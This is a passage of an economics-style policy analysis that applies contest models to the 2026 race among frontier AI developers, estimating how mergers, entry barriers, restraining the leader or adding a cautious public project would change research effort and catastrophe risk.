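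A country acts as one contestant only if someone coordinates its companies' research, and no one does that in the United States in 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI compete for the same customers, and neither shares in the other's profits. But the government has more influence over them than it used to. In May the White House was preparing to become a gatekeeper for the most powerful models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). After the September accord, it was considering whether to make the commitments legally binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026).

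Companies currently choose how fast to develop AI, while governments affect which chips those companies can buy and when they can release a model. It is therefore better to count companies when predicting research budgets. Counting countries becomes better if governments start to fund or direct the research themselves, or if a limit on speed has to bind both American and Chinese developers.

### Do unreleased models hide the true order?

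Public scores reflect when a company released a model rather than when it built it. At the recent pace, a company that keeps its best model private for three months hides about 3.5 points of progress. Companies wait different lengths of time before release, so the public ranking may differ from the ranking of their best models, including private ones.

Anthropic may have been ahead of OpenAI for some time before it took the public lead on Epoch AI's general index in June 2026. OpenAI held the public record on that index in April, but Anthropic had already built Claude Mythos Preview, which it withheld from the public because of safety concerns. On Epoch AI's separate cybersecurity index, Mythos Preview scored 165, against 162 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. This evidence is limited to cybersecurity, and some scores on that index come from only a few tests.

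Anthropic still had at least one unreleased model in November. *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* (Linford, 2026) describes a research system that used it to prove a 2008 conjecture about quantum computing. Other developers may have private models too, so this doesn't show that Anthropic's real lead was larger than its public one.

In a contest model, rivals' beliefs about who is ahead matter as well as the facts. A company that sees only public models may think it is level with a competitor that is months ahead, and keep spending when it would otherwise give up.

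### Is a small lead decisive?

In today's market, a small lead doesn't win every customer. In September, four companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Z.ai) each had a model that no competitor could beat on both performance and cost per task, according to Artificial Analysis. A customer with a small budget and a customer who needed the best results could therefore reasonably choose different suppliers. Kan and colleagues observe that many tasks don't justify the price of Fable 5.2. These facts favor a contest model with a low r, in which several companies share the market.

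By November, only three companies had models on that list, and most of the models were OpenAI's. This is slight evidence that the market has become more concentrated, though a new release could reverse that.

The larger uncertainty is whether the companies are competing for today's market or racing to automate AI research. If they are racing to automate research, the winner might use its AI to improve faster than anyone could follow. A two-month lead could then decide the race, even if it adds little to current sales. We can't tell from today's competition for customers how decisive the race to automate research would be.

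The lead on Epoch AI's index passed from one company to another five times between September 2024 and August 2026, and twice more that autumn, when GPT-6 Astra overtook Anthropic's models and Fable 5.2 then overtook GPT-6 Astra. These changes suggest that there is no runaway favorite, but they don't settle the matter, because a weaker contestant sometimes wins in both the lottery contest and the all-pay auction.

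The lead changed hands seven times, but only among OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. OpenAI held it for 596 of the 719 days (83%) from September 12, 2024 to September 1, 2026. Google led twice, for 16 and 23 days. Some of the changes may not be real, because the margins of error on successive record scores overlap.

### Do weaker developers stay out?

All eight companies in the table above kept releasing better models between August 2025 and August 2026, including those that were months behind. The all-pay auction predicts instead that only the top two will compete if companies know how strong their rivals are. Meta and xAI have released more models since August 2026. On a test of tax work in Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, Meta's Muse Wonder 1.0 passed 6% of attempts and xAI's Grok 4.7 passed 5%, compared with 4.8% for GPT-6 Astra.

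These companies had some reason to continue. Anthropic rose from fifth in August 2025 to first a year later, so a company's current rank does not reliably predict its chances in the next round. The all-pay auction model can account for this if contestants are unsure of one another's strength.

But releasing a model doesn't mean a company is trying to take the lead. Thinking Machines, an American newcomer, released Inkling 2 Mini in November. It scored 20 on the index where the leaders score about 60, though it performs well for its size, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). Amazon's Ergo likewise competes mainly on price. Companies that give up on first place and sell cheaper models instead behave much as the all-pay auction predicts.

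Weak developers also spend little in the lottery contest. Suppose two companies value the prize at 100 and six others value it at 60, perhaps because their costs are higher. All eight compete, but the leaders spend 24.3 each and the others 1.6 each. The effective number of contestants is 2.8. In an all-pay auction with the same values, the leaders would spend an average of 50 each and the other six would spend nothing.

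Meta's behavior in 2025 fits neither prediction well. It spent heavily on catching up when its best model was about a year behind, which is hard to explain if Meta expected to stay that far behind. It may have expected to reach the top, or thought that even third place would be profitable.

The present field looks most like a lottery contest with two or three strong contestants and several weaker ones, but the evidence comes mainly from model releases. A much better test would be how much computing power the trailing companies devote to capability research. If xAI or Meta devotes almost none to trying to overtake the leaders, the all-pay auction fits better. If either uses nearly as much as Anthropic or OpenAI, it probably still expects to overtake them or to profit from a lower place.

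## Merging developers, blocking entrants and removing the leader

A government that wanted to change the field of frontier developers could merge some of them, keep newcomers out, remove or restrain the leader, or add a developer that puts safety first. The effects depend on how close the race is and how decisive a small lead is. The table shows total effort in two hypothetical races. In the close race, three developers value the prize at 100, 90 and 60. In the other, the leader values it at 300 and its rivals at 100 and 90. When two developers merge, the new developer keeps the higher of their two values.

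| Change | Close race, lottery contest | Close race, all-pay auction | Runaway leader, lottery contest | Runaway leader, all-pay auction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.9 | 85.5 | 81.8 | 66.7 |
| Two strongest merge | 37.5 | 48.0 | 69.2 | 58.5 |
| Strongest leaves | 36.0 | 50.0 | 47.4 | 85.5 |
| Newcomer at 95 joins | 63.2 | 92.6 | 85.8 | 66.7 |

Shrinking the field lowers total effort in every case except one, when a runaway leader leaves an all-pay auction.

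These totals assume that nobody else enters. In the earlier free-entry example, with a prize of 100 and an entry cost of 4, five contestants compete. If two of them merged, a newcomer could take the empty place and break even, and total effort would return to 80. A policy to reduce the number of developers therefore usually needs a barrier to entry as well.

### Merging developers into one project

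In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, teams give up safety only to get ahead of rivals, so a single team with no rivals would take every precaution. Gan's formulas imply something similar. If only one developer remained, and its AI was as dangerous as each of the original three, it would take about 55 months to finish instead of 18, and the chance of catastrophe would be about 4% instead of 75%.

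Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that consolidation helps in some circumstances. Dziuda, one of the three researchers, told UChicago Harris that governments might limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain, so that they have the resources for both safety and new capability.

A merger's effect on the risk of disaster depends heavily on which developers merge. In the version of Armstrong and colleagues' model where teams know one another's capabilities, three teams with capabilities of 3.0, 2.6 and 2.5 and an enmity of 0.5 face a 20% risk. If the two strongest merge, the lead grows to at least 0.5 and the risk falls to zero. If the two weakest merge and reach 2.9 together, the lead shrinks to 0.1 and the risk rises to 80%. Competition authorities usually object less to a merger of weaker firms, even though that is the merger that raises the risk in this example.

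Some proposals go as far as a single national project. In Situational Awareness' *IV. The Project*, Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that the leading American companies would "voluntarily" merge, with the government in charge. One reason for such a project is security. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a RAND report that found that, without government help, it may be impossible to stop a determined state from stealing AI models. But a single project would not necessarily be slow. The same paper quotes a US congressional commission that in 2024 wanted a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing" to artificial general intelligence (AGI).

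The most detailed case against a merger is Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), which concludes, with a lot of uncertainty, that centralising would probably do more harm than good. Its main objection is that a merger would concentrate power. A single project would have no competitor with the expertise to expose misconduct and little reason to sell its best AI to anyone else. It would also work closely with the government, which would make a coup easier. Lawmakers could impose checks, but the project might later be powerful enough to ignore them. The contest models include only effort, profit and disaster, so they can't be used to weigh this danger.

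Foreign rivals further weaken the case for merging. If all the American developers merged and one equal Chinese developer remained, Gan's model would still give a 53% to 55% chance of catastrophe. Forethought considers a more hopeful possibility, that pooling computing power would give the United States a bigger lead and let it slow down later. By Gan's formulas, three developers that pooled their computing power and kept using half of it for capability research would finish in about 12.5 months. They could instead use a sixth of it and still finish in 18 months.

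But China might respond by merging its own developers, and it might be politically hard to slow down a project set up to beat China. Forethought can't tell whether racing between the two countries would increase or decrease.

A merger also reduces the number of separate attempts. If each of three developers tries a different safety method with an independent 30% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 66%. If each also has an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 27%. More attempts therefore help when one success is enough, but they also add risk when one failure is enough to cause the harm. They raise the risk of theft too, since a thief needs to break into only one company. Forethought points out that a single project would have fewer weak points but would attract more serious attacks.

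Merging may be most useful when developers are alike. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find that competing firms are more likely to deploy AI too early when their technologies are similar. Competition can also cause the opposite problem, in which firms wait to learn from a rival's experiments.

Companies might get the benefits of merging without doing so. In Gan's model, if every developer published its capability findings immediately, nobody could get ahead and each would bear all the danger that its research added. They would then slow to the pace of a common rule, which takes 69 months and carries a 6% risk. In practice, companies would publish late or keep some research private, and foreign rivals could use whatever they published.

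### Keeping newcomers out

In a race modelled as an all-pay auction, a licensing requirement or a limit on chips affects the pace only if it keeps out a newcomer that would have reached the top two. Rules aimed at small developers would therefore do little to slow the leaders, though they could still reduce danger if even a small developer's AI might cause a catastrophe.

Chinese developers are the clearest candidates for close challengers, since some of their models are only months behind and their main weakness is a lack of computing power. Anthropic argues that America and its allies shouldn't make it easier for China to catch up. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) instead proposes barring countries from importing advanced chips unless they have an internationally certified system for regulating frontier AI.

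A weak barrier to entry can be worse than none. In the earlier example with one incumbent and one follower, raising the entry cost from 1 to 2 makes it worthwhile for the incumbent to keep the follower out, and total effort rises from 50 to 73.7. An entry cost of 9 lowers the total to 49, but the incumbent makes all of that effort, so the highest individual effort is still almost twice what it was at an entry cost of 1. An outright ban avoids this problem because the incumbent no longer has to deter anyone, although two incumbents would still race each other.

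Limits on chips can also restrict the developers already in the race. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, this could make a disaster more likely if there are few developers, because each would have fewer resources for safety.

Many critics suspect that the incumbents would benefit most. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* argues that stricter rules would probably entrench Anthropic and undermine its competitors. The rules may do this and still make the race safer, since a company with secure profits has more to lose from a catastrophe. Timing is a bigger problem, because companies that expect only those at the frontier to get licences have a reason to hurry before the rules take effect.

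### Removing or restraining the leader

The exclusion principle implies that an AI race can intensify when the leader withdraws, but only if the race is very decisive, the leader is far ahead and the next two developers are close together. Anthropic and OpenAI were roughly level in November 2026. In an all-pay auction with two equal leaders, removing one never raises total effort, because their combined effort already equals the full value of the prize. The principle might apply if an unreleased model had put one company far ahead and its rivals knew it.

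In Armstrong and colleagues' model, removing the leader can also make a race less safe. When three teams have capabilities of 3.0, 2.6 and 2.5, removing the leader raises the risk of disaster from 20% to 80%, because the remaining two are almost level. If the third team's capability were 2.0, removing the leader would lower the risk to zero.

Gan's developers are identical, so the model can't show this effect, but it can show what happens when one of the three slows down. Each developer starts with half of its computing power on capability research, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%.

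| Restrained developer's research share | Rivals' research share | Chance of catastrophe | Chance if all three adopt that share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |

The developer in the first row has slowed to the pace that all three would choose together. Its rivals cut their research only from 50% to 35%, so its slowing reduces the risk about a quarter as much as a common rule would. Most of that reduction comes from the restrained developer's own AI becoming less dangerous. If the rivals hadn't slowed at all, the risk would still have fallen to about 61%.

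When one developer holds back, its rivals may speed up. Each now has a better chance of winning, which gives it more to lose in a catastrophe but can also make a head start more valuable. Gan finds that when one of three equal developers slows down slightly, the others slow down too only if the prize is more than three times the stake each keeps whoever wins. The prize must be more than eight times the stake with four developers and more than fifteen times with five, so one developer's restraint is more likely to make its rivals speed up when there are more of them.

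The lottery contest is less encouraging than Gan's table, because if one of three equal contestants cuts its effort from 22.2 to 5, the other two each raise theirs to 24.8. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, however, find that competitors should slow down if one firm can convincingly commit to doing so.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a leader may pause while its rival keeps racing, and wait until either the rival or progress in safety catches up. The pause can reduce the danger because only the more advanced firm's capability matters. The model has two firms, so its conditions for a lasting pact don't carry over directly to races with more firms.

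OpenAI provided a partial test in September 2026, when Reuters reported that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, due in October, because the model fell short in alignment tests. Its rivals kept releasing models. Google released Gemini 4 Argon in October, and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, but release dates don't show whether either company changed its research plans. The test was only partial because OpenAI held back one model but stayed in the race, releasing GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

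Some AI companies now say they want a slower race. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for slower improvement in AI capabilities. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Amodei's company was winning at the time. A rule that slowed everyone equally would preserve the lead it would lose by slowing alone. But self-interest doesn't make the proposal wrong. Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris that firms may support common rules because these reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety.

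*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that employees asked the government in July to help build the tools for a slowdown. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests several rules for all American developers. One would require them to use at least 70% of their computing power to serve customers and 25% for published safety research, which leaves 5% for capability research. In Gan's model, a common limit of 5% lowers the chance of catastrophe to 40%, and the extra safety research would probably lower it further. The AI Futures Project adds that slower American progress would slow China, because the models Chinese companies could copy or steal would be less advanced.

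Another of its options is to limit the danger each company creates, for example to an average 1% chance of catastrophe a month. A limit per company allows more total danger as the number of companies grows. Over 17 months, three companies at that limit would have about a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe between them, and six would have a 64% chance. To keep the total from rising, the limit would have to fall whenever a developer entered. Assessing each company's danger also involves judgment, so a hostile government could use the assessments to hold back a company it disliked, while a rule about computing power would treat all companies the same.

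### Adding a cautious developer

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a public project that puts safety before speed can sometimes make the race safer, by winning or by leading private firms to be more careful. UChicago Harris says that Switzerland is pursuing a similar idea. The obvious objection is that a public project strong enough to win also gives private firms another rival.

The earlier example in which firms divide their resources between speed and safety can show both effects. The winner's share of spending on speed is again the chance of disaster. Two private firms compete, and a public project with the same resources joins them:

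| Public project's share spent on speed | Chance that it wins | Private firms' share spent on speed | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| No public project | – | 42.9% | 42.9% |
| 20% | 5% | 43.1% | 42.0% |
| 30% | 13% | 44.4% | 42.5% |
| 40% | 24% | 46.9% | 45.2% |
| 30%, and it shares the benefits | 17% | 40.6% | 38.8% |

A very cautious project hardly ever wins, so it makes little difference. A faster one wins more often but makes the private firms hurry, and at 40% the race is more dangerous than before. In the last row, if the project builds a safe AI, each private firm receives half of what winning would have been worth. The private firms then have less to lose if the project wins, so they slow down. At least in this example, sharing the benefits matters more than how cautious the project is.

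Anthropic is the best-known private company to enter the race with the aim of being cautious. Amodei writes that its founders wanted to show that a company could build AI carefully and still succeed, and so create a "race to the top" on safety. Forethought agrees that competition can improve safety. Companies may scrutinise one another's systems and publish safety research to look more responsible than their rivals, and they may build safer AI if customers want and can recognise it. *Two Anthropics* argues that the founders' idea conflicts with what the company has become, a business valued at $380 billion in February 2026.

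By then Anthropic had grown from a small newcomer into a company its rivals couldn't ignore. In an all-pay auction, a close challenger raises total effort more than any other kind of entrant. Anthropic may also have made its rivals more careful, but nobody knows how fast or how safely they would have worked without it.
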